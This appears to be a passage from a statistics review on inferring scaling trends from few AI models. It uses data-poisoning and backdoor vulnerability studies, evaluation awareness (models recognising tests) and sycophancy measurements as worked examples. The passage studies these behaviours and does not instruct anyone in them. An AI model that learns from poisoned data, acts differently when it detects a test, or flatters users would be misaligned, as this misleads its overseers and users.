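Bowen and colleagues also estimated a separate slope for each family, and Gemma-2's was the lowest. A negative slope would mean inverse scaling, with larger Gemma-2 models learning less harm than smaller ones. But they had not predicted which family would differ, and they recognised that a slope chosen for being the lowest is probably too low.

If all eight families have the same true slope and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard error σ, the lowest of the eight estimates will on average be 1.42σ below the true slope, purely because of noise. Even when the true slopes differ, the family with the lowest estimate is likely to have both a low true slope and noise that lowered its estimate further.

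Their main remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of the families, and pulls noisy estimates further. It assumes that the true slopes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that the estimate b_s for family s equals its true slope plus noise with standard error σ_s. If the noise is independent between families, the corrected slope is

w·b_s + (1 − w)·μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ_s²).

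The values of μ and τ come from the eight estimates themselves. The version that Bowen and colleagues used also allows for correlated noise.

In a hypothetical example, μ is 0.06, τ is 0.05 and one family's estimated slope is −0.10. If the standard error of that slope is 0.05, w is 0.5, the corrected slope is −0.02 and the probability that the true slope is negative is about 71%. If the standard error is 0.025, w rises to 0.8, the corrected slope is −0.068 and the probability exceeds 99%.

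As a check, they applied a frequentist method by Andrews and colleagues, the hybrid estimator, which makes no assumption about how the true slopes are distributed. Its median estimate is built so that the true slope lies below it about half the time, even though the family was picked for its low slope. Its 95% intervals allow for the selection in the same way. After five epochs, the two methods gave these results for Gemma-2:

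| Data set | Slope after shrinkage | Probability of inverse scaling | Hybrid median | 95% hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | −0.063 | 0.962 | −0.122 | −0.207 to −0.035 |
| Sentiment Steering | −0.141 | >0.999 | −0.141 | −0.224 to −0.058 |
| Code Backdoor | −0.011 | 0.637 | −0.028 | −0.106 to 0.050 |

The evidence for inverse scaling is strongest for Sentiment Steering, where the hybrid interval lies below zero after every epoch. For Harmful QA, the hybrid interval lies below zero only from the third epoch on. After the first epoch, the probability of inverse scaling is above 99.9% in the Bayesian analysis, but the hybrid interval runs from −0.067 to 0.060. For Code Backdoor, every interval includes zero, and the Bayesian estimate after the second epoch is positive. The paper's overall conclusion that Gemma-2 "likely" shows inverse scaling therefore fits two of the three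 data sets.

Both methods also rely on the standard errors of the family slopes, which come from very few models. With 23 models in eight families, at least one family has only two models. The fitted line for that family passes exactly through the two models' average scores, so if every model has a run at every poisoning rate, clustering by model gives the slope a standard error of zero. The formula then sets w to 1 and doesn't shrink the slope at all, even though two is the fewest models that can give a slope.

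The correction applies to the claim about Gemma-2, but removing Gemma-2 from the pooled regression creates a separate selection problem. If the eight true slopes were equal, dropping the lowest estimate would bias the average of the other seven upward by about 0.20σ, more than half of that average's standard error. It would also make the remaining families look more consistent than they are. This bias matters less where Gemma-2 clearly differs from the rest. It matters most for Code Backdoor, where the evidence that Gemma-2 reverses the trend is weakest and the result is significant only when Gemma-2 is excluded.

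### Distillation and the next family

Bowen and colleagues justify examining the results without Gemma-2 by pointing to its effect on the pooled slope. They call that effect concerning if other developers are unlikely to reproduce Gemma-2's pattern or, in the final version, if they "cannot replicate" it. Both wordings make the argument depend on which model families the regression is meant to represent. If future families resemble the other seven, the regression with Gemma-2 understates their risk. The study offers little evidence that they will, since one family in eight broke the pattern for unknown reasons.

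The revised version suggests distillation as a possible cause. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. According to Google's *Gemma explained*, Google trained the 27B model from scratch and distilled the 2B and 9B models from it. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report, attributes significant gains in quality to distillation, even with the same amount of training text.

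Within Gemma-2, the smaller models differ from the largest in training method as well as size. A family intercept can't correct for this, because it removes only what all models in a family share. If distillation makes small models easier to poison, Gemma-2's negative slope may reflect training method rather than size. As with Qwen's training data, that would justify excluding the family when estimating the effect of size, but not when forecasting future models if other developers also distil their small ones.

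Meta did this too. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) notes that Llama-3.2 1B and 3B were made by pruning a Llama-3.1 model (cutting parts out of it) and then distilling. Two developers are too few to show how common the practice is, but they suggest that Gemma-2 is not an isolated case. The Llama-3.2 models were not among the eight families, so those results don't show whether they share Gemma-2's vulnerability.

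It is also unclear whether distillation is the cause. Bowen and colleagues no longer mention it in the final version, which leaves open whether the small Gemma-2 models are unusually vulnerable or the large ones unusually robust. A direct test would poison models of equal size and similar architecture, some distilled and some not. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* made such a comparison, but for how models represent truth internally. Llama-3.2-1B, which was distilled, and TinyLlama-1.1B, which was not, had the same probe score to three decimal places. Distillation evidently doesn't have to change everything about a small model, but a truth probe score is only weak evidence of how quickly a model learns harmful behaviour.

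Bowen and colleagues used the shrinkage model only to judge Gemma-2, but it could also forecast the slope of a new family, because it treats each family's slope as a draw from a distribution. With the invented values above, μ = 0.06 and τ = 0.05, a new family would have about a 12% chance of a negative slope. Researchers would not have to decide whether Gemma-2 belongs in the data, since the forecast would include it as evidence of how much families vary. However, eight families give only a rough estimate of τ.

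### Later work on poisoning and size

Several later studies examined poisoning across model sizes, but none is a direct replication because they poisoned the data for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on up to 20 times more clean data. Vulnerability was therefore roughly flat when measured in examples, but as a percentage of the training data, the largest models needed only about a twentieth as much poison as the smallest.

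Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same number and the same percentage of harmful examples, so their slope is the same whether poisoning is measured by count or by percentage. In the pretraining study, larger models also trained on more clean data. This extra data might have cancelled out a tendency for larger models to learn more from each poisoned example. If so, both studies could be right.

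*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite. It simulated propaganda planted in public online discussions and measured how often models then preferred the answer the propaganda favoured. After pretraining, the effect was roughly the same at all sizes. After instruction tuning, about 40% of it remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. For the smallest model at the highest dose, the shift fell from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4. All these models are smaller than the smallest one in the fine-tuning study, so the results can't refute that study's trend, but they show that the apparent effect of size can depend on whether researchers measure before or after a later stage of training.

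The amount of training matters too. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) trained models of four sizes on data mixed with gibberish or with unexpected switches into French, and fitted scaling curves at several checkpoints. Both the slope and the intercept changed as training went on.

Similarly, in an exploratory analysis in the fine-tuning study, Bowen and colleagues tested whether the effect of model size weakens when the data contain less poison, which matters because real attackers may control far less than 0.5% of a data set. For Sentiment Steering, the effect of size was weaker at lower poisoning rates after one epoch (p = 0.018) but stronger at lower rates after five epochs (p = 0.024). A researcher who had measured after only one of these epochs could have reported a significant result in either direction.

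## When removing an outlier is justified, and how to measure its influence

Chaudhary and colleagues removed the Qwen2.5 family from their trend in evaluation awareness, and Bowen and colleagues reported their poisoning results with and without Gemma-2. Each family was an outlier, meaning it lay far from the pattern in the other data. Distance alone doesn't justify removing a model. A model can lie far from a trend because someone measured it wrongly, because it isn't the kind of model the trend describes, or because the trend is wrong. A researcher needs to know which applies before removing it, but she can measure how much the result depends on the model without knowing the cause.

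### Three reasons a model can lie far from a trend

A measurement is faulty when the recorded number is not the quantity the researcher meant to measure, for example because she ran the model with the wrong chat template or her scoring program misread its answers. She needs direct evidence of the fault, such as an error log or a garbled transcript. An odd score is a good reason to look for a fault, but it doesn't prove there is one. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, distinguishes outliers from erroneous values and points out that a value can be erroneous without being an outlier. So a researcher who finds a fault in one model's measurement has to check the other models for it too, including those that fit the trend. She should then rerun the affected models if she can, because deleting them throws away information she could recover.

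A fault also affects only some of a model's measurements. When Manek asked models directly whether prompts came from tests, Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of them, and the rate was equally low on different hardware. That is a reason to distrust the model's accuracy figure, but not to discard its probe score, which came from the model's activations and did not depend on its answers. The probe score is the highest of all 11 models, so someone who wanted a flatter trend might be tempted to discard it anyway.

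A researcher can justify removing a model with a correct score if it falls outside the population the trend is meant to describe, such as a raw pretrained model in a study of chat assistants. She has to define that population, document the property that places the model outside it, and apply the same rule to every model with that property. Chaudhary and colleagues did not establish such a property for Qwen, since they never tested whether it had seen the benchmark they used. For Gemma-2, a researcher interested only in models trained from scratch could leave out the 2B and 9B models, which Google distilled. That rule would not justify removing the whole family, because she would have to keep the 27B model, and it would also require her to drop every distilled model from other developers.

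The remaining case is a model that doesn't fit the trend, even though its score is correct and it belongs to the population the researcher claims to describe. It is evidence about that population, and if she removes it, she has shown the trend only for the models that fit. She may instead narrow her claim, for instance to models trained without distillation, as long as readers can tell which future models the narrower claim covers. They can't tell from "all families except Qwen", because nobody knows which future families will resemble Qwen.

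Often the cause remains unknown, as it did for Gemma-2. The model should then stay in the main analysis, with the other result alongside.

### Exclusion rules that are not blind to the hypothesis

A researcher without logs or documentation might turn to a numerical rule, such as removing every model more than two standard deviations from the fitted line. Although it looks neutral, this rule favors the trend she has already fitted, because it removes the models that agree least with it. The remaining models lie closer to the line, so the standard error shrinks. Leaving out the 16-billion Alder model had this effect in the invented example.

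André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher’s Hypothesis*, measured the effect of such rules in experiments that compare groups. Psychologists often look for outliers within each experimental condition, comparing each person with the average of their own group. This assumes that the groups differ, which is the hypothesis being tested. In simulations and a re-analysis of existing data, André found false-positive rates as high as 43%, instead of the intended 5%. The problem arose across many statistical tests, cut-offs and sample sizes. André concluded that any exclusion procedure can raise the false-positive rate if it is not blind to the hypothesis, and found no such increase when the rule ignored which group a person was in.

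For a regression, a blind rule computes residuals (the vertical distances from the fitted line) from a fit that leaves out the variable of interest. In a scaling study, that means judging each AI model's score without regard to its size. Karch showed that if size does affect scores, such a rule tends to remove the models that show the trend most clearly, because the smallest and largest models have the most unusual scores. In Karch's simulations, where the true slope was 1, removing points more than two standard deviations out made the estimated slope 6% to 13% too small on average. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope 95% to 96% of the time without removal, but at most 93% of the time with it, and in some conditions never. More data made the coverage worse, because the intervals narrowed around a slope that was still wrong.

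Karch also found that blind removal can produce false positives when two groups have equal means but unequal spread. André's simulations missed this because their groups always had identical distributions. Another reply to André, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defends excluding outliers separately within each condition when a common cut-off would worsen selection bias. It argues that the right rule depends on how the bad data came about. A single cut-off across model families could likewise remove sound models from a family with generally high scores and miss a faulty model whose score looks ordinary.

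A rule based on distance alone therefore cannot replace evidence about the measurement or the population. A researcher can keep the search for that evidence blind by having a colleague check every model's logs and documentation before either of them sees the scores.

### Leverage and Cook's distance

Manek's 11 models show how much a single exclusion can matter. A least-squares line fitted to all 11, with best-layer AUROC plotted against the base-10 logarithm of parameter count, has a slope of −0.072, so AUROC falls by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. The standard error is 0.036 and p is 0.08. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.15 to 0.01, includes both a steep decline and no change.

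How far one model can pull this line depends partly on its leverage, which for a line with one predictor is

h_i = 1/n + (x_i − x̄)² / S, where S = Σ(x_j − x̄)².

Here n is the number of models and x̄ is their average x. Leverage depends only on the models' sizes and is highest for the smallest and largest. Its average across the models is always k/n, where k is the number of fitted coefficients. With an intercept and a slope fitted to 11 models, that average is 2/11, or 0.18.

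Leverage is the potential to move the line. Whether a model actually does so depends also on its residual, r_i. Removing model i changes the slope from b to b(−i), and the difference has an exact formula:

b − b(−i) = [(x_i − x̄) / S] · [r_i / (1 − h_i)].

Qwen2.5 0.5B, for example, lies 0.087 below the line and has a leverage of 0.35. The first bracket is −0.94/3.45, or −0.272, and the second is −0.087/0.65, or −0.133. Their product is 0.036, so without this model the slope would be −0.072 − 0.036 = −0.108.

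Cook's distance, named after the statistician R. Dennis Cook, combines leverage and residual into a measure of how far all the fitted values move when one point is left out:

D_i = r_i² · h_i / [k · s² · (1 − h_i)²],

where s² is the residual variance, 0.0045 in this case.

| Model left out | Leverage | Residual | Cook's distance | Slope without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.35 | −0.087 | 0.68 | −0.108 |
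| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.15 | +0.027 | 0.02 | −0.067 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.10 | +0.050 | 0.03 | −0.069 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 | −0.026 | 0.01 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.17 | +0.060 | 0.09 | −0.082 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.31 | +0.061 | 0.27 | −0.094 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | +0.001 | 0.00 | −0.071 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | −0.048 | 0.04 | −0.067 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.27 | −0.088 | 0.44 | −0.044 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.21 | +0.097 | 0.35 | −0.049 |
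| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 | −0.048 | 0.03 | −0.074 |

Llama 3.2 1B has the largest residual but only the third-largest Cook's distance, because its size is less extreme. Two common rule-of-thumb cutoffs for Cook's distance give different results for these data. No model has a distance above 1, the first cutoff. Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 27B are above the second, 4/n (0.36 here), and Llama 3.2 1B is just below it.

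Whether the decline is significant depends on which of those models is removed. It is significant without Qwen2.5 0.5B (p = 0.02), but not without Gemma 2 27B (p = 0.27) or Llama 3.2 1B (p = 0.19). A researcher could describe any of these exclusions as removing one influential point. Chaudhary and colleagues objected to small Qwen models because they scored too high for a rising trend, whereas the smallest Qwen model here scores too low for a falling trend. Cook's distance is useful for finding where a result is fragile, but not for judging whether a score is wrong.

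### Leaving out a whole family

Models in one family may all lie away from the others for the same reason. Checking them one at a time can then miss most of their influence. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for the combined influence of any set of points, G:

b − b(−G) = (X₋G′X₋G)⁻¹ · X_G′r_G.

In this formula, b is the intercept and slope together. X has one row per model, containing a 1 and the model's x. The subscript G marks the rows in the set and −G the rows outside it, and r_G holds the set's residuals from the full fit. The last part adds up the pulls of the removed models. The inverse depends only on the remaining models, and the same pull changes the line more when there are fewer of them or their x values are closer together.

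The changes in slope from removing each of the six Qwen models separately add up to 0.060. Removing all six together changes the slope by 0.109, nearly twice as much.

*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) recommends leaving out one cluster at a time. With families as clusters, this means refitting once per family. The table also shows the slopes when each family has its own intercept.

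| Models in the fit | Number | Slope | Standard error | p | Slope with family intercepts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | −0.072 | 0.036 | 0.08 | −0.053 | 0.21 |
| Without Gemma 2 | 8 | −0.033 | 0.040 | 0.45 | −0.026 | 0.59 |
| Without Llama 3.2 | 9 | −0.052 | 0.036 | 0.20 | −0.040 | 0.27 |
| Without Qwen2.5 | 5 | −0.181 | 0.036 | 0.015 | −0.184 | 0.08 |

Leaving out Qwen turns an unclear result into a significant decline two and a half times as steep. At 70 billion parameters, the line fitted to all the models predicts an AUROC of 0.64, while the line fitted without Qwen predicts 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. A paper that reported only the last row could claim that larger models are less able to recognise tests. Manek kept all the models and did not make this claim. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the same family and reported the opposite trend in a different set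 of models.

The p-value of 0.015 is also weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from five models in two families and is calculated as if the five were independent, although models from one family have much in common. It is not corrected for the fact that a researcher could have left out any of three families. Giving each family its own intercept raises the p-value to 0.08 and barely changes the slope.

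MacKinnon and colleagues use the leave-one-out slopes to calculate a standard error that allows for correlation within clusters. In its usual form, with F families, this is

SE² = [(F − 1)/F] · Σ(b(−f) − b)²,

where b(−f) is the slope without family f. For all 11 models, it gives a standard error of 0.096 instead of 0.036, and p rises from 0.08 to 0.53. Three families are too few for this figure to be precise, and MacKinnon and colleagues warn that such inference can be unreliable when there are few clusters or very unequal ones. Still, it shows how much the usual p-value depends on treating the models as independent.

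They also measure the leverage of a whole cluster by adding up the leverages of its members. Qwen has 1.18, Gemma 2 has 0.52 and Llama 3.2 has 0.31, for an average of 0.67. They suggest that a cluster with five times the average probably has high leverage and one with twice the average probably does not. In this example the leverages add up to 2, so no family can have more than three times the average, and none can meet that guideline for high leverage. With so few families, it is better to refit without each one in turn and look at the results.

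### The smallest set that reverses a result

Leave-one-out fits test only the groups a researcher thought of. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, search for the smallest share of the data whose removal would change a conclusion, for example by reversing a slope's sign or making the slope statistically insignificant. Trying every subset would take too long in a large study. With 400 observations, there are about a billion ways to remove four, and testing them all would take 33 years at one second per analysis.

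Their shortcut gives every observation a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the result changes as that weight falls. For the slope of a line, the influence score of observation i is

ψ_i = (x_i − x̄) · r_i / S.

The predicted change in slope from removing a set of observations is the sum of their scores. To reverse a negative slope, the researcher removes observations in order of score, starting with those that pull the slope down most, until the predicted slope passes zero. She then refits the line without them. If the refitted slope is positive, she has proved that the conclusion depends on those observations, even if the approximation was rough.

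Broderick and colleagues applied this to a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4, and removing 15 changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a significant result with the opposite sign. This kind of sensitivity can occur even with sound data, a large sample and a correct model whenever the effect is small relative to the noise, and standard errors do not reveal it. Broderick and colleagues advise treating a sensitive result as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than discarding it. The same concern applies to a trend meant to cover future models.

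The shortcut can fail when outliers are clustered together. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, simulated 1,000 points with a downward slope and added ten points far to the right and much higher up. The line fitted to all the points had a slope of 0.52, but without the ten it was −0.99. The shortcut selected some of the ten and some ordinary points, and refitting without its selection left the slope positive. Each of the ten seemed unimportant on its own because the other nine kept the line from moving much, an effect called masking. A model family whose scores are all too high for the models' sizes could escape detection in the same way.

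A greedy search avoided this failure. It removes the point with the greatest exact effect, refits the line, and repeats. It found all ten points, and Huang and colleagues could make it fail only with data constructed for that purpose.

In a typical scaling study, though, the researcher doesn't need a shortcut. Eleven models have 2,048 subsets, and a computer can fit them all almost instantly. For Manek's data, the smallest set whose removal makes the slope positive has four models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The greedy search finds the same four. The shortcut wrongly predicts that no removal could reverse the sign, because all the influence scores that pull the slope down add up to only 0.050, less than the 0.072 needed. The scores are too small because they leave out the factor 1/(1 − h_i), which matters here because each of so few models has high leverage.

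Reversing the trend's direction therefore requires removing more than a third of the models, but removing only Qwen2.5 0.5B makes the trend significant. A study should state which conclusion it tested for robustness. The trend's direction is also uncertain, even though it is hard to reverse by removing models, because the confidence interval for all 11 models includes zero.

Some point always has the most influence, so even a large influence may be no more than chance would produce. Konrad and Kuschnig offer a test, based on the statistics of extreme values, of whether the greatest influence in a data set exceeds what ordinary sampling variation would produce. To estimate that variation, they split the remaining data into blocks and record the greatest influence in each, but 11 models are too few for this.

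### Alternatives to deletion

Karch recommends keeping outliers and using methods that limit their effect. Sladekova and Field (2025), in *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science*, note that least squares gives the smallest possible error only in certain situations. It does poorly in others partly because it squares the residuals, so a point twice as far from the line contributes four times as much to the total.

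Huber loss squares small residuals but lets large ones grow only linearly:

loss(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ.

DeepMind's researchers used Huber loss in 2022 to fit the scaling law behind their Chinchilla language model to data that include five outliers. The researcher has to choose δ, which adds another degree of freedom. A standard choice is 1.345 times a robust estimate of the residuals' standard deviation. For Manek's data this is 0.099. The largest residual is 0.097, so the method doesn't reduce any model's weight, and the Huber fit is identical to the least-squares fit.

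Huber loss also gives little protection against a point with very high leverage. Huang and colleagues simulated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and added one point a million units away on both axes. That point pulled the least-squares slope to nearly +1, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through it. Huber loss can't correct this, because it only reduces the effect of large residuals and this point's residual is tiny.

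A median-based slope, often called the Theil–Sen estimator, takes the slope between every pair of points and uses the median:

b = median of (y_j − y_i)/(x_j − x_i).

Barthelemy (2019), in *Tomography of scaling*, studied such pairwise slopes for cities and showed that noise dominates when two cities have similar populations. The same happens with models of similar size. Between Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B, the AUROC rises by 0.144 while the size barely changes, which gives a slope of +1.95, against −0.072 for the line fitted to all the models. Such a pair has little effect on the median slope, which is also −0.072 over all 54 usable pairs. But the method can withstand arbitrary errors in only about 29% of the points. Six of the 11 models are Qwen models, and without them the median slope is −0.178, so it depends on Qwen almost as much as the least-squares slope does. Robust methods help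 against a few stray points, but they can't resolve a disagreement between model families.

A hierarchical model estimates that disagreement. Each family has its own intercept and slope, and the slopes come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Bowen and colleagues' shrinkage of Gemma-2 is based on this model. In Manek's data, the separate slopes are −0.008 for Qwen2.5, −0.150 for Gemma 2 and −0.375 for Llama 3.2. A simple version that assumes equal noise in all families estimates μ at −0.14, with a standard error of 0.08, and τ at 0.13. It shrinks Llama's slope to −0.26, because two models of similar size provide little information about a slope, and leaves Qwen's almost unchanged at −0.014.

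The average slope of −0.14 is about twice the slope of the single line. When all families share one slope and have separate intercepts, Qwen contributes 74% of the estimate and Llama 4%. In the hierarchical model, Qwen contributes 41% and Llama 22%, because the model weights families more equally when their slopes differ a lot. This weighting is reasonable for predicting a new family, but it gives two small Llama models considerable influence over the forecast. Three families also provide very little information about τ, and one unusual family can both shift μ and inflate τ.

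Hierarchical models also need to be checked for influential data. Broderick and colleagues found that a hierarchical analysis of seven trials of small loans, including the Mexican one, could be sensitive too when a small fraction of the households was removed.

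## How much a handful of models can show

Manek's 11 models come from only three families, and many scaling studies in AI safety are about as small. Such a study can establish less when it has fewer models, and also when its models are more closely related, because a model nearly identical to another adds little new information.

### Effective sample size

Models in one family often behave alike. *PhyloLM* (2024) compared the words that models produced in the same contexts and recovered the known families from these outputs alone. Scores can also depend on family as much as on size. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions in 91 languages. At 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 answered 34.7% correctly and Qwen 3 answered 54.5%, the same score as Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters.

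Medical researchers face the same problem when they survey several patients from each practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that the effective sample size lies between the number of practices and the number of patients. If all the patients in a practice were identical, measuring a second one would add no information.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between families. For estimating an average score, n models in families of m models each are worth

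n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

independent models. Ten models in four families have an average m of 2.5. If the families are unequal, m has to be replaced by the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n. For families of 5, 2, 2 and 1, like the ten models named in the evaluation-awareness study, that gives 3.4.

| ρ | Effective sample, families of about equal size | Effective sample, families of 5, 2, 2 and 1 |
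|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |

The last figure is below four because a simple average gives the largest family half of the weight.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains that, for a slope, the loss of precision also depends on how similar the model sizes within each family are. If each family's models are close in size, the loss is about as large as in the table. If all families cover the same range of sizes, a family with generally high scores raises the line without tilting it, and the slope loses no precision. Even then, ten models provide only four examples of how the slope varies between families, and a forecast for a new family depends on that variation.

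The value of ρ varies between behaviours and can be low. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on clinical questions and attributed 9% of the variance in accuracy and 17% of the variance in dangerous overconfidence to family. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) estimated the variance between families at zero after adjusting for size and release date. Such estimates are often exactly zero when there are few families, so this result is weak evidence that families don't matter.

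More prompts, tasks or training seeds make each model's score more precise, but they don't add models to the trend. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model (1.94 against 1.71). In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53). Both differences had p-values below 0.001 in an analysis of about 6,500 responses. This is good evidence that these particular models differ, but it provides only two comparisons between model sizes, and they point in opposite directions.

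### What ten points can establish

The correlation r between size and score ranges from −1 to 1, and for a line with one predictor, r² equals R². The table shows how large r must be for p to fall below 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval around an observed r of 0.7. Both calculations assume independent points with normally distributed scatter.

| Independent points | r needed for p < 0.05 | R² needed | 95% interval if r = 0.7 |
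|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.80 to 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.26 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.45 to 0.85 |

The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, z = ½·ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.7 and ten points, z is 0.867 and its standard error is 0.378. The interval for z runs from 0.126 to 1.608, which converts back to correlations of 0.13 and 0.92. So if a study of ten unrelated models finds a correlation of 0.7, size could explain anywhere from less than 2% to about 85% of the variation in scores.

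If people pay attention only to significant results, small studies also tend to exaggerate the trends they find. With ten independent points, a slope must be at least 2.3 times its estimated standard error to be significant. If the true slope equals its standard error, about one study in seven will find a significant slope, and those slopes will average more than twice the true one. In a power law, doubling the slope squares the predicted growth factor, so if the true increase over some range of sizes is threefold, the predicted increase is ninefold.

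The size of the exaggeration depends on power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. In simulated comparisons of two groups, *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* found that significant results overstated the true difference by a factor of about 1.4 at a power of 0.46 and 1.8 at a power of 0.22. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an example from Gelman and Carlin with a power of 0.06, in which significant estimates were 9.7 times too large on average and 24% had the wrong sign. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when power is below 50%, the confidence intervals around significant results contain the true value less often than they should.

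This exaggeration comes from selecting results, so it would disappear if researchers published every slope they estimated and readers gave them all equal attention.

### Standard errors that allow for families

Standard errors clustered by family allow a family's models to deviate from the line together. For the slope of a line, the basic form is

SE² = Σ_f [Σ_(i in f) (x_i − x̄)·r_i]² / S²,

where r_i is a model's residual and S is the sum of squared deviations of x from its mean. The inner sum adds up the contributions of all models in family f before squaring. If a family's models are all large and all lie above the line, their contributions reinforce one another and the standard error grows.

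With few families, this standard error is usually too small. Least squares chooses the line that keeps the residuals small, so a big family pulls the line towards itself, and its residuals understate its distance from the true trend. The families' contributions also add up to zero, so with four families only three can vary freely. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard tests with 5 to 30 clusters can give too many false positives, and report rates of 10% where the rate should be 5%. No number of clusters is always safe. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, 20 can be enough in very favourable cases, but 200 can be too few if, for example, one cluster is much larger than the rest.

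The simplest remedy is to use a stricter threshold, taken from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of families minus one. With four families, the slope must be 3.2 standard errors from zero instead of about 2. MacKinnon and colleagues find that this is often still not strict enough. The leave-one-family-out standard error, which rose to 0.096 for Manek's data, tends to be more reliable.

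They also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap. The researcher fits the data as if size had no effect, then randomly flips the signs of the residuals, always flipping a whole family together. She refits the line to many such artificial data sets, and the p-value is the share of them in which the slope's t-statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. Four families allow only 16 patterns of signs. Reversing every sign just reverses the slope, so the patterns give eight distinct results, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125, if the real data count as one of them. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six families. Versions with more varied random multipliers can produce smaller p-values, but they don't add information about other families.

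Another method, which MacKinnon and colleagues attribute to Ibragimov and Müller, estimates a slope for each family and treats those slopes as the observations. Wu and Wei's study of safety probes has 20 models in five families. Doubling model size multiplies probe error by an estimated 0.76, 0.79, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.93 in the five families, which corresponds to power-law slopes between −0.40 and −0.10. The slopes average −0.25, with a standard error of 0.05 and a p-value of 0.01, so there is good evidence that error falls with size in families like these. But the 95% prediction interval for the slope of a sixth family runs from −0.61 to +0.12. Even with 20 models, it would not be very surprising if larger models in a new family had slightly worse probes.

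### When family and size rise together

Clustered standard errors can correct the estimated precision of a slope, but not a slope that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a researcher records how often each of six models, two from each of three families, helps with harmful requests.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 1 billion parameters, 4% | 2 billion, 3% |
| Elm | 8 billion, 8% | 16 billion, 7% |
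| Fir | 64 billion, 12% | 128 billion, 11% |

In every family, the larger model helps less often. Yet a line fitted to all six models rises by 1.24 percentage points per doubling in size, with an R² of 0.88 and a p-value of 0.006. At 1,024 billion parameters, this line predicts a rate of 16%. If the Fir developer built a model that size and the trend within its family held, the rate would be 8%.

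The line rises because the developers of larger models happen to have trained them to refuse less. The usual checks don't detect this. Leaving out each family in turn gives slopes of 1.27, 1.10 and 1.10, which look stable. The leave-one-family-out standard error is only 0.16, and p is still 0.02 with the stricter threshold for three families. Giving each family its own intercept does reveal the decline. A family with only one model contributes nothing to the slope in such a fit, however many prompts the researcher runs on it.

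Declines of this kind also occur in practice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that classify text as safe or unsafe. ShieldGemma's accuracy fell from 62.4% at 2 billion parameters to 54.7% at 9 billion, and LlamaGuard-3's fell from 59.9% at 1 billion to 48.4% at 8 billion. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) fitted trend lines across model families and found that larger models wrote more vulnerable code when prompts were poorly specified. It cautions that such comparisons mix the effect of size with differences in architecture, training data and alignment.

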